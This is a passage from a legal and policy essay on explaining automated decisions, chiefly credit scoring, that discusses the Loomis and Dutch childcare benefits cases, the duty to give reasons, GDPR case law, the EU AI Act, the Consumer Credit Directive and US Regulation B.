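The company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how COMPAS had weighed the facts about him. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court still upheld his sentence. The justices pointed out that he could check the 21 questions and answers in his COMPAS report and could use other information to argue that the scores were wrong. They allowed judges to consider such scores but not to treat them as the deciding factor, and required judges to explain which other factors independently support the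 sentence. They also ordered that sentencing reports carry written warnings, including one that the scores can identify high-risk groups but not a high-risk individual.

Requiring independent reasons is close to what Górski wants from banks. The court could rely on this requirement because the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. But the judge also cited the high risk score as a reason, and Loomis could not properly test it. His expert witness testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. A decision-maker can leave a score unexplained without weakening the justification only if the other reasons are enough to justify the decision.

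Two justices agreed with the result but were uneasy about the score. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance. She added that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect Loomis's right to due process.

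### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials acted on risk scores they could not explain. Górski, following other scholars, writes that the authorities relied on the results because "computer said so". Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives a fuller account, in which officials played a larger part.

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began using a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits. They had trained it on past applications classed as correct or incorrect. The model gave points for several dozen risk factors, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Low-scoring applications went through automatically. The highest-scoring ones went to an official for review, and the family's payments stopped at once. The official was not told why the score was high. Parents who asked what was wrong with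 their applications often got no answer.

The officials then decided for themselves whether to label a parent a fraudster, under very harsh rules. If a childcare contract was missing a signature, the authorities could reclaim everything they had paid, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amnesty International does not blame the model for all the harm. Officials deferred to it most clearly at the start, when the authorities suspended a family's payments and the official handling the file had no reason to give except the score.

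Better letters would have helped, but they might still have left out why the authorities had opened a file. Suppose an official had written to a mother that her contract lacked a signature, that the rules required one, and that she therefore had to repay the money. Even if the facts were true and the conclusion followed from the rule, she would not have learned that the authorities had opened her file partly because she was not a Dutch citizen.

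The Dutch government relied on a similar distinction in its defence. It said the country's data protection authority had not established that officials stopped anyone's benefits because of nationality. Amnesty replied that selecting people for checks partly by nationality was already discrimination. This seems right, so a justification should also cover the choice of whom to investigate.

### The duty of public bodies to give reasons

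Private lenders can generally refuse a loan for commercial reasons, as long as they follow specific rules such as those against discrimination. Public bodies get their powers from the law and often have to show that they used them properly. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) describes a "principle of motivation", under which an authority must state the legal basis for a decision and show how the facts bear on it, so that the citizen can understand and contest it. Górski wants something similar from banks. His comparison between banks and courts needs more defence than he gives it, because a bank does not normally owe anyone a loan in the way a benefits office owes money to people who qualify.

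*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) compares how the duty to give reasons varies between several legal systems. European Union institutions must state their reasons, and the EU's Court of Justice treats a missing or inadequate statement as a procedural defect, even if the decision was lawful in substance. In Australia, when a statute calls for written reasons, the decision-maker must set out findings on the material facts and refer to the evidence for them. American courts judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. English law, on which *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* draws, has no general duty to give reasons, although withholding them is sometimes unlawful. English courts look at the whole process by which an official reached a decision.

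Using an algorithm does not remove these duties. The Supreme Court of India based the duty to give reasons on natural justice in its 2010 *Kranti Associates* decision, and according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the duty applies to administrative decisions whatever tool assisted them. In France, according to *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), the administration's duty to explain also limits which algorithms it may choose. A French office could not excuse a missing explanation by saying that the model it bought is inscrutable. The French rule is stricter than the European expert group's guidelines, which accept records and audits in place of an explanation when the model is a black box.

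Courts often face a stronger version of the duty. Brazil's constitution makes judicial decisions void if they lack reasons. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that a post-hoc explanation of a model cannot meet such a duty, because a legal answer gets its force from official acts, such as a legislature with the proper authority passing a rule on a certain date and perhaps amending it later. A correct account of why a model retrieved the rule would not show that the rule was still in force.

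### Reasons written afterwards

The main objection to relying on justifications is that people can write good reasons for a decision they made on other grounds. When Loomis sought a new sentence, the trial judge said that the old one would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and found that the judge had given the score little or no weight, although at sentencing he had named it as a reason for ruling out probation. The judge may have been right, but nobody can repeat the hearing without the score to check. A lender can test a similar claim, such as that an applicant's short time at her address made no difference, by replacing her four years with the average of six. She then scores 530, and the lender still refuses her.

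Language models make justifications easy to write. Górski suggests that they could draft these from the facts of a case and the output of technical methods, with a layer of expert rules to support them. He acknowledges that the results may only seem convincing. A lender could also ask the same model to defend the opposite decision, and would probably get an equally fluent letter.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that a duty to give reasons is useful partly because it puts pressure on the person deciding, who has to slow down and may discover that the decision has no good basis. They point out that a letter drafted after a model has produced its score cannot have this effect on the model. The letter can still make the lender's authority easier to accept, which is dangerous if the reasons are false. However, the duty can put pressure on the people who choose the inputs and the cutoff,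 and on an employee who has to approve the reasons before a refusal takes effect.

One remedy is to hold decision-makers to the reasons they gave. In 2020 the US Supreme Court restated this rule for federal agencies, which may later elaborate on their original reasons but may not supply new ones. Suppose our lender cites the missed payment, which then turns out to belong to another customer. Under a similar rule, the lender could not claim instead that her income was too low, and would have to use her corrected score.

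A lender bound in this way takes a risk by giving a false reason, but someone still has to discover that it is false. Brandes designed automatic checks for decision records and found that a false record passes all of them. He also cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records.

Reasons can be empty as well as false. EU law requires online platforms that restrict a user's content to explain why it falls under the rule they applied. Brandes examined 25 published statements from 25 platforms, using a language model to grade them and then checking the grades. Eighteen of the statements contained no free text giving that explanation. The sample is small, and users may have received more explanation than the platforms published, but the result suggests that a duty to give legal reasons can become a regulatory fiction too.

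Consistency across cases is a harder test to pass. If a lender refuses an applicant because one missed payment is too risky on an income of 30,000 euros, then on Schauer's account it commits itself to a general rule. Yet the loan formula gives 560 points, enough for a loan, to a person with the same income and missed payment who has lived at one address for twelve years. Comparing the two files would show that the stated reason left out length of residence. The applicant sees only her own file, so a supervisor or researcher would have to make the comparison. They would also have to ask whether the rule is acceptable, since a lender can apply a discriminatory rule consistently.

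Auditors can go further and compare the stated reasons with the model and its data. The Dutch data protection authority did this when it established in July 2020 that nationality played a part in the childcare benefits model. The finding required technical evidence about what the model used, and Górski's broad reading of the right to explanation accordingly includes a technical account as well as a legal one. It came seven years after the tax authorities adopted the model. Amnesty reports that the authorities' secrecy obstructed several oversight bodies, so auditors also need the power to demand the model and the records behind it.

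## What European Union law requires

Three European Union laws let a borrower who is refused a loan demand an explanation herself, without waiting for an auditor to look into her case. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has covered automated decisions since May 2018. A new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, specifically covers loans. The AI Act adds duties for those who build and use high-risk systems, and most of these duties apply from December 2027. The laws overlap but differ in what a person may ask and whom she has to ask.

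| Provision | Who explains to whom | What they must explain | Closest reading | Start date for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 | The organisation responsible for the data, to the person | Why it uses the data, and the logic of a solely automated decision | Technical, in lay terms, with a brief statement of purpose | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender, to the borrower | The credit assessment, including the logic, risks and effects of automated processing | Technical, in lay terms | 20 November 2026 |
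| AI Act, Articles 13–14 | The provider, to the deployer | How to interpret outputs, and the system's intended purpose and limits | Both | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, to the affected person | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision | Unsettled | In practice, 2 December 2027 |

### The dispute over the GDPR

The GDPR places its duties on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to use someone's personal data. Under Article 13, a lender that collects data from a loan applicant, such as her income, must give her certain information at that time. Article 14 covers data the lender gets from elsewhere, such as a payment record from a credit agency, and Article 15 lets her ask for the information later. All three articles require the controller to state its purposes for using the data. If the controller makes automated decisions of the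 kind that Article 22 restricts, it must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and likely consequences of this processing for her.

The duty to state purposes fits the reading of explainability as understanding of purpose, but it requires little detail. A lender can probably meet it by writing "to assess your creditworthiness", without explaining why it predicts defaults rather than profits or who set the cutoff at 560.

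Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives the example of an online credit application refused automatically. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view, and contest the decision.

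Recital 71 lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards, but Article 22 does not mention an explanation. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties on their own, so lawyers disagreed about whether the right existed.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued that it did not, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one particular decision. The European Parliament had wanted a right to the second kind in the binding text, and the legislators left it in the recital, which suggested that they had meant to. Articles 13 and 14 also apply when a controller obtains the data, usually before it has decided anything, so the "logic involved" could only be the general logic. Article 15 uses the same words and speaks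 of "envisaged" consequences, which lie in the future. On this view, people had only a limited right to be informed. Wachter and colleagues regarded this as a defect and suggested ways to repair it. (Floridi's *AI4People*, with its principle of explicability, followed a year later.)

Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* that Articles 13 to 15 create the right without relying on the recital. They argued that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, so it must at least allow her to exercise her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation were separate. Most models always give the same output for the same inputs, so a complete account of the system, together with the person's data, also explains her result.

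This is clearly true of the loan formula, because anyone who has it and the applicant's three inputs can calculate the score of 520. A general account helps less with a large network, because one short enough to read will not let anyone calculate a single score.

Even a clearly established right to an explanation would have covered few decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubted such a right would be effective, partly because many types of automated decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules. Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which left companies an obvious way to avoid it. A lender could have an employee approve each refusal, or a credit agency could say that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision.

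### SCHUFA and the agency that decided nothing

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed the credit agency's version of this argument in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). SCHUFA, a private German agency, groups people with others who have similar characteristics and uses those others' past behaviour to predict whether they will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the decisions.

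The German court hearing OQ's case saw that this could leave her unable to get information about the logic from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to provide it because it had not made the decision, and the lender did not have it.

The CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court's main reasons were that treating the score as merely preparatory would risk circumventing Article 22, and that in the case before it a poor score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases".

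This puts the duty on the organisation that knows the calculation, which makes sense on the technical reading. It helps less on the purpose-level reading, because an agency may not know why a customer set a cutoff at 560. The word "strongly" is also imprecise. A lender whose staff overturn one automatic refusal in a thousand clearly draws strongly on the score, but it is harder to say whether a lender does so if its staff overturn one in four.

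OQ's case also involved a German rule that asks for something closer to justification. Lenders may use a score only if the data behind it are demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a recognised statistical method. A score may not rest exclusively on address data, and if it uses any, the person must receive notice beforehand. The loan formula's 5 points per year at an address might count as a use of address data. A lender could explain such a score perfectly and still break this rule. (The German court had serious doubts about whether the rule was itself compatible with Article 22.)

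### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

SCHUFA settled who could owe an explanation, but not what the explanation had to contain. That question came up in the case of CK, an Austrian customer. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the court held that this did not enable her to understand how the agency had arrived at her score. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city refused because it thought the agency had already said enough, although the agency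 had told her nothing new since losing.

The information CK did receive was also suspicious, because it seemed to describe a different calculation. It indicated that her credit standing was very good, while the assessment used to refuse her the contract treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

The next Austrian court appointed an expert to decide what the agency had to hand over. The expert's list included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this.

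In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result in their case. The Court reasoned that the information exists mainly so that people can use their rights under Article 22, and that they cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument. The Court also cited Recital 71 as an aid to interpreting Article 15. The judgment ends most of the dispute about whether the right exists for solely automated decisions.

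The Court requires the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. It based this test partly on a comparison of translations of the GDPR. The word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in Dutch and Portuguese and importance in Spanish and Polish, and the Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that mean "procedure" and "principles". The explanation must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

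A controller therefore cannot comply merely by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The expert's list had this problem, at least as a description of what CK should receive. The loan formula is probably simple enough to send, with the applicant's figures filled in. If the lender used a neural network, sending her the weights would amount to sending a complex formula, and sending a log of each multiplication would amount to describing every step. Both might be useless to her even if they represented the model accurately.

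The Court added that the complexity of the operations does not relieve a controller of its duty to explain. This is much stricter than the European expert group's fallback for black boxes. A lender that makes solely automated decisions has to either explain its network or use a model it can explain.

The words "actually applied", on their natural meaning, also require an explanation to be faithful. If the Austrian court found that the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had described to CK, the agency would have to explain the difference. A language model's written reasons would fail this requirement if they left out something that changed its decision. Approximations such as LIME are harder to classify, and the Court did not discuss them. A simple formula that imitates a network for applicants similar to the one being assessed is not the procedure the network followed, but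 a lender might argue that it accurately conveys the principles the network applied.

### The hint about counterfactuals

The CJEU suggested that, for a credit profile, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU says a little more cautiously that this "could in particular be appropriate".

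The lender might write to the refused borrower that an income of 50,000 euros would have got her the loan. Counterfactuals like this suit the Court's test in some respects, because they are short and the lender can check them on any model.

They can also draw her attention away from a missed payment that belongs to another customer, but other parts of the GDPR reduce this danger. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the system used, and Article 15 separately entitles her to a copy of the data so that she can check it. She could then spot a missed payment she did not recognise, but she would have to think to ask for the copy and read it closely.

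This is the technical reading, written for a layperson. The operative test concerns how the controller used the person's data. The Court also speaks of "reasons" and "principles", and it repeats advice from earlier regulators' guidelines that controllers should find simple ways to explain "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on in reaching" a decision. These words might support a demand for more. But a lender can apparently meet the test without saying why it settled on 560 points or showing that the refusal was right, so the judgment does not give Górski the justification he wants.

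### Trade secrets

Both credit agencies had relied on trade secrecy. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known in the relevant field, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The numbers 2, −60 and 5 in the loan formula could well qualify if the lender took such steps.

Austrian law went further and generally denied people access to their data whenever access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because a member state cannot decide in advance how to resolve every conflict between access and secrecy. A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. It might check the formula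 and let the person see only part of it.

This procedure also allows some of the checking that the Austrian court wanted. A judge who has both the formula and the explanation can check whether they match, which CK could not do on her own.

Although the Court does not require controllers to disclose the whole algorithm, even short explanations can reveal secrets. If the lender tells the applicant that either 20,000 euros more income or eight more years at her address would have been just enough, she can work out that the formula treats one year as equivalent to 2,500 euros of income. Applicants or a competitor could recover much of the formula by comparing several such explanations.

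The procedure is also slow. More than five years passed between CK's victory in October 2019 and the CJEU's judgment, which the court in Vienna then had to apply. The dispute concerned a contract worth 10 euros a month. Most people will not litigate for that long, so the judgment's effect depends heavily on regulators. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers only twelve days after the judgment to alert its members to the right to information about credit scoring.

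### A proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of bills to simplify EU digital law. Article 22 would have stated when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A controller could have treated an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

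The member states' governments seem unwilling to accept the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that these changes appeared to have been dropped from the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. Nothing is final yet, and the consultancy usd, in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, expects agreement on the remaining parts of the package in the first half of 2027. Until then, the existing Article 22 and the CJEU's interpretation still apply.

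### What the AI Act requires of providers

The GDPR governs the use of personal data and does not specifically require software companies to build systems that their customers can explain. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act impose a similar requirement for high-risk systems. They mainly benefit the deployer and help the applicant only indirectly.

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that could lead to risks, and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A company that sells a scoring model might therefore tell a lender how often people with a given score default and warn that the score is less reliable for applicants with short credit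 histories.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override it. At the lender, the overseer might be a loan officer who sees the 520 and has to judge whether to trust it in this case.

The two articles draw on both readings. Interpreting an output can require some understanding of how the model produced it, and Sovrano and colleagues' ranking of explanation methods is one attempt to identify which methods would help. The purpose-level part is narrow. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that "intended purpose" means the use intended by the provider. The instructions might specify that a model is for scoring small consumer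 loans, but they would not explain why a particular lender bought it, for example to reduce defaults or to reduce staff.

The Act ties purpose to accuracy by defining a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. By this definition, the pneumonia model would have performed badly as a guide to who needed urgent care.

The phrase "where applicable" is a weakness because a provider whose model cannot produce explanations of its outputs might argue that the item does not apply. The provider must still enable deployers to interpret the output, but it is unclear how much explanation this general duty requires. When an applicant asks the lender for an explanation, the lender has to rely on whatever the provider has supplied.

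### Article 86: the role of the system

*Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives the affected person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's "role" in the process that led to the decision and of the decision's "main elements". The right covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring. The decision must have legal effects or affect her to a similar degree, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

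Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act does not require the decision to be solely automated. If a loan officer considers an AI-generated credit score and refuses the loan, the applicant can still ask for an explanation. This fills a gap left by Article 22, because most lenders could add a person to the process.

The "role" of the system is useful to know and is not quite the same as its logic. The score might have decided the outcome, or it might have been one of five documents the officer considered. An applicant will want to know how the model works if the score decided the outcome, but should ask about the other four documents if it counted for little.

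"Main elements of the decision" is vaguer. It could mean the factors that most affected the score, which is the technical reading. But the phrase refers to the decision and not the output, so it could also cover the grounds on which the lender acted, including the officer's own reasons and the cutoff. In that case, a lender might have to write something like this:

> Our software scored your application at 520. Our officers normally refuse applications below 560, and the officer who read yours found no reason to make an exception. The main elements were your missed payment and your income.

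This goes beyond a list of contributions because it describes what people did with the score. It still does not explain why the lender uses the software or why a missed payment is a good reason to refuse someone. No reading of "main elements" clearly requires the first explanation, and only a generous reading requires the second.

### When Article 86 applies

It is hard to say exactly when this right begins. The July 2026 amendment left the Act's general start date at 2 August 2026 but moved the requirements for systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). The later date applies only to Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026.

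However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not apply yet. An applicant who invoked Article 86 today would probably be told that no system is legally high-risk under Annex III yet. She could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists, but the article also requires those systems to be "high-risk". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reaches the same practical conclusion and treats the right as following the high-risk timetable.

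A second provision may matter more in the long run. It exempts operators, including deployers, from the Act if their high-risk systems were already on the market or in use before the start date, unless the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, a lender could install a scoring model in November 2027, leave its design unchanged, and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. According to the amendment's preamble, the exemption also covers further copies of the same model sold later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private lenders have no such deadline.

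Lenders usually refit their models periodically to newer loans. If refitting counts as a significant change in design, most existing models will eventually lose the exemption. Otherwise, old models will have a legal advantage over new ones.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

For ordinary loans, the most useful right may be the one in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive. A directive takes effect through national laws, so details may vary between countries. Under Article 18(8), as reproduced by Lawplayer, the right arises whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" the automated processing of personal data. The borrower can then ask the lender for human intervention, which has three parts:

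- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision;
- a chance to express her point of view;
- a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

This right avoids several of the difficulties above. It applies even if a loan officer is involved, because the processing need not be the sole basis for the decision. The processing need not involve AI either. The loan formula may fall outside the AI Act, but a computer that applies it to a borrower's income and payment record is processing personal data automatically. The borrower makes her request to the lender, even if the score came from an agency.

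The last point could recreate the gap in OQ's case, because a lender may not know how the agency calculated the score. The lender will presumably have to get enough information from the agency to answer, and it takes a legal risk if it buys scores from an agency that refuses to explain them.

Much of the wording comes from the GDPR, so Górski argues that the GDPR is an important guide to what the explanation must contain, though he notes that not everyone agrees. If he is right, courts will probably apply the test from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* here too. The duty to explain "risks" is new. It might require a lender to warn, for example, that its score is often wrong about people who have recently moved to the country. A borrower in that position could then raise this when asking for a review.

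The Directive also limits the information a lender may use, even if the lender explains its decisions. According to the European Parliament's summary, social networks do not count as an external source of information for creditworthiness assessments. The score in Selbst and Barocas's example, which used social media data and reduced a racial disparity, would therefore face legal problems in the EU even if the engineers had good reasons for it.

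### Does the Directive displace Article 86?

Article 86 applies only "to the extent that" EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. Arguably, it therefore adds nothing for consumer loans, because the Directive already entitles the borrower to an explanation of the assessment, the logic behind it and its effect on the decision. Article 86 covers the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. That role is hard to separate from the system's effect on the decision, and the logic of the assessment will usually include the main elements.

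The argument is good but incomplete, because "to the extent that" calls for comparing the two rights piece by piece. The Directive requires an explanation of the credit assessment, whereas Article 86 covers the decision. A lender might find an applicant creditworthy but refuse her because an AI system predicted that she would repay early and pay little interest. If that system were high-risk, Article 86 could still require an explanation of this part of the decision.

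Borrowers may not lose much when the Directive's right displaces Article 86, since the Directive's right started a year earlier, covers simpler software, and makes no exemption for old models. People scored for reasons other than consumer credit have more at stake. Suppose an employee of the phone company in CK's case had weighed the agency's score against her record as a customer and then turned her down. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions might not apply if the employee had not relied strongly on the score, and the contract might not count as consumer credit. Article 86 could then be her only right to an explanation.

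### What consumer groups want from Article 86

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) sets out how the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), which represents more than 40 national consumer groups, wants the Commission to interpret the right. BEUC wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. It also wants any deployer that believes it owes no explanation to give reasons for refusing within a short deadline. Under BEUC's proposal, a consumer would first obtain an explanation and then, if it suggested a breach, complain to the authority that supervises AI systems.

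Under BEUC's ambitious reading, the explanation would cover the purpose of the system, the specific data used, and how the system got from the data to the outcome. This combines the purpose-level and technical readings. The explanation would also help consumers recognise breaches of the Act itself, such as biased data, poor validation or a lack of effective human oversight.

BEUC argues that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should also govern Article 86, partly because both concern a "right to explanation" and use the word "meaningful". The shared wording is weak evidence, since the two laws require explanations of different things. BEUC's argument from purpose is better. The CJEU worked out what the GDPR explanation must contain by asking which rights it serves. The AI Act gives people a right to complain about breaches, and a person who knows nothing about how a lender used the system has little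 to put in a complaint.

Even so, the quality of the training data does not fit easily into "the main elements of the decision taken". The lender may also not know about it, because the provider trained the model. And a lender that had neglected human oversight would be unlikely to admit this in a letter to a customer. An authority that can demand the provider's documents is much better placed to discover these problems, and a complaint as brief as "my score makes no sense" might be enough to prompt an investigation.

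BEUC concedes that guidelines may not be enough and that the EU may eventually have to change the law. It is also uncertain whether there will be guidelines on Article 86. The July amendment restated which provisions on high-risk systems the Commission must write guidelines about, and Article 86 is not among them. The list covers Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, so providers and deployers can expect advice on Articles 13 and 14.

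## What laws and financial supervisors elsewhere require

American lenders have had to give applicants reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before most lenders used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, imposes this duty, and Regulation B supplies the details. According to the legislative history of the Act's 1976 amendments, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, Congress thought consumers should be told more than that they had failed to meet a lender's standards. They would benefit from knowing the specific reason, such as "their short residence in the area" or a recent change of job.

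### Reasons without the "how or why"

Under Regulation B, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they have a right to receive them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the official commentary on these rules. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, but it sets no fixed number.

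These rules fit the technical reading. They are strict about faithfulness but much less strict about how much the lender has to say. A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", and it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", which drops the word "short" from Congress's own example. The instructions for Regulation B's sample forms still repeat this rule in the copy on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, checked on 24 August 2026.

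If the lender in the running example were American, it could send this notice:

> We are unable to approve your loan application. Our principal reasons are: missed payments, income, length of residence.

The applicant can guess that her income was too low, but she cannot tell that she scored 520, that she needed 560, or that a clean payment record alone would have been enough. The notice also omits everything a purpose-level explanation would include, such as why the lender predicts defaults and who chose the cutoff.

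The commentary requires a lender to disclose the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see its connection to creditworthiness. A lender that gave points for installing a web browser would have to write "web browser" if this was a principal reason, but it would not have to explain the connection.

### Two lawful lists of reasons

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a credit score. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. It may use another method if the results are substantially similar to those of either.

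Suppose that people who only just get a loan earn 50,000 euros on average, have missed one payment, and have lived at their address for five years. Their average score is 500 + 100 − 60 + 25 = 565. The two comparisons then come out as follows:

| Factor | Her points | Average points, all applicants | Shortfall | Average points, those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 40 |
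| Missed payments | −60 | −30 | 30 | −60 | 0 |
| Years at address | 20 | 30 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

For a linear formula, comparing the applicant with all applicants gives the same numbers as SHAP, and the missed payment ranks first among the reasons. Comparing the applicant with people who just passed removes the missed payment from the list, because those people have typically missed one too. The lender could then send a notice that mentions only income and length of residence.

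Both lists are accurate answers to slightly different questions, but they could have very different effects. If the missed payment belonged to another customer, only a notice that mentioned it would point her to the error. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate federal law, gives her some protection by requiring the lender to tell her if it relied on outside information such as a credit report. But she would still have to consider for herself whether the report was wrong.

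Regulation B has one clear advantage over the GDPR's rules on automated decisions in that it also covers human decisions. An American lender therefore cannot escape the duty to give reasons by adding a person to the process. If a loan officer decides, the reasons must come from what the officer actually reviewed. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but the officer refuses her, the lender must give the officer's reasons. If her score falls in a grey area and the officer's review leads to a refusal, the reasons must come from both stages.

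### The withdrawn guidance on complex algorithms

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (June 2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders owe refused applicants specific and accurate reasons, even when their models are too complex for them to identify those reasons. A second circular, 2023-03, addressed lenders that relied too readily on the reasons printed on the sample forms.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on its website. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day. The bureau meant to keep reviewing the documents, so the withdrawal "is not necessarily final", according to the official notice quoted in the law firm Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025).

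The withdrawal removed the CFPB's statement about complex models but did not change the Act, Regulation B or the commentary. A lender that cannot tell which factors its model scored against an applicant still cannot be sure that it has disclosed the principal ones, so the argument in the 2022 circular still holds. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains to lawyers how they can keep using the withdrawn documents in court. Lenders no longer have a clear warning about how the CFPB would read the rules, and applicants have lost some confidence that it would enforce them that way.

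### California: purpose, logic and outcome

California's new rules require much more than a list of factors. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover businesses that use "automated decisionmaking technology" for significant decisions about people. According to the payments news site PYMNTS, these decisions include providing or denying financial or lending services. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the automated-decision provisions.

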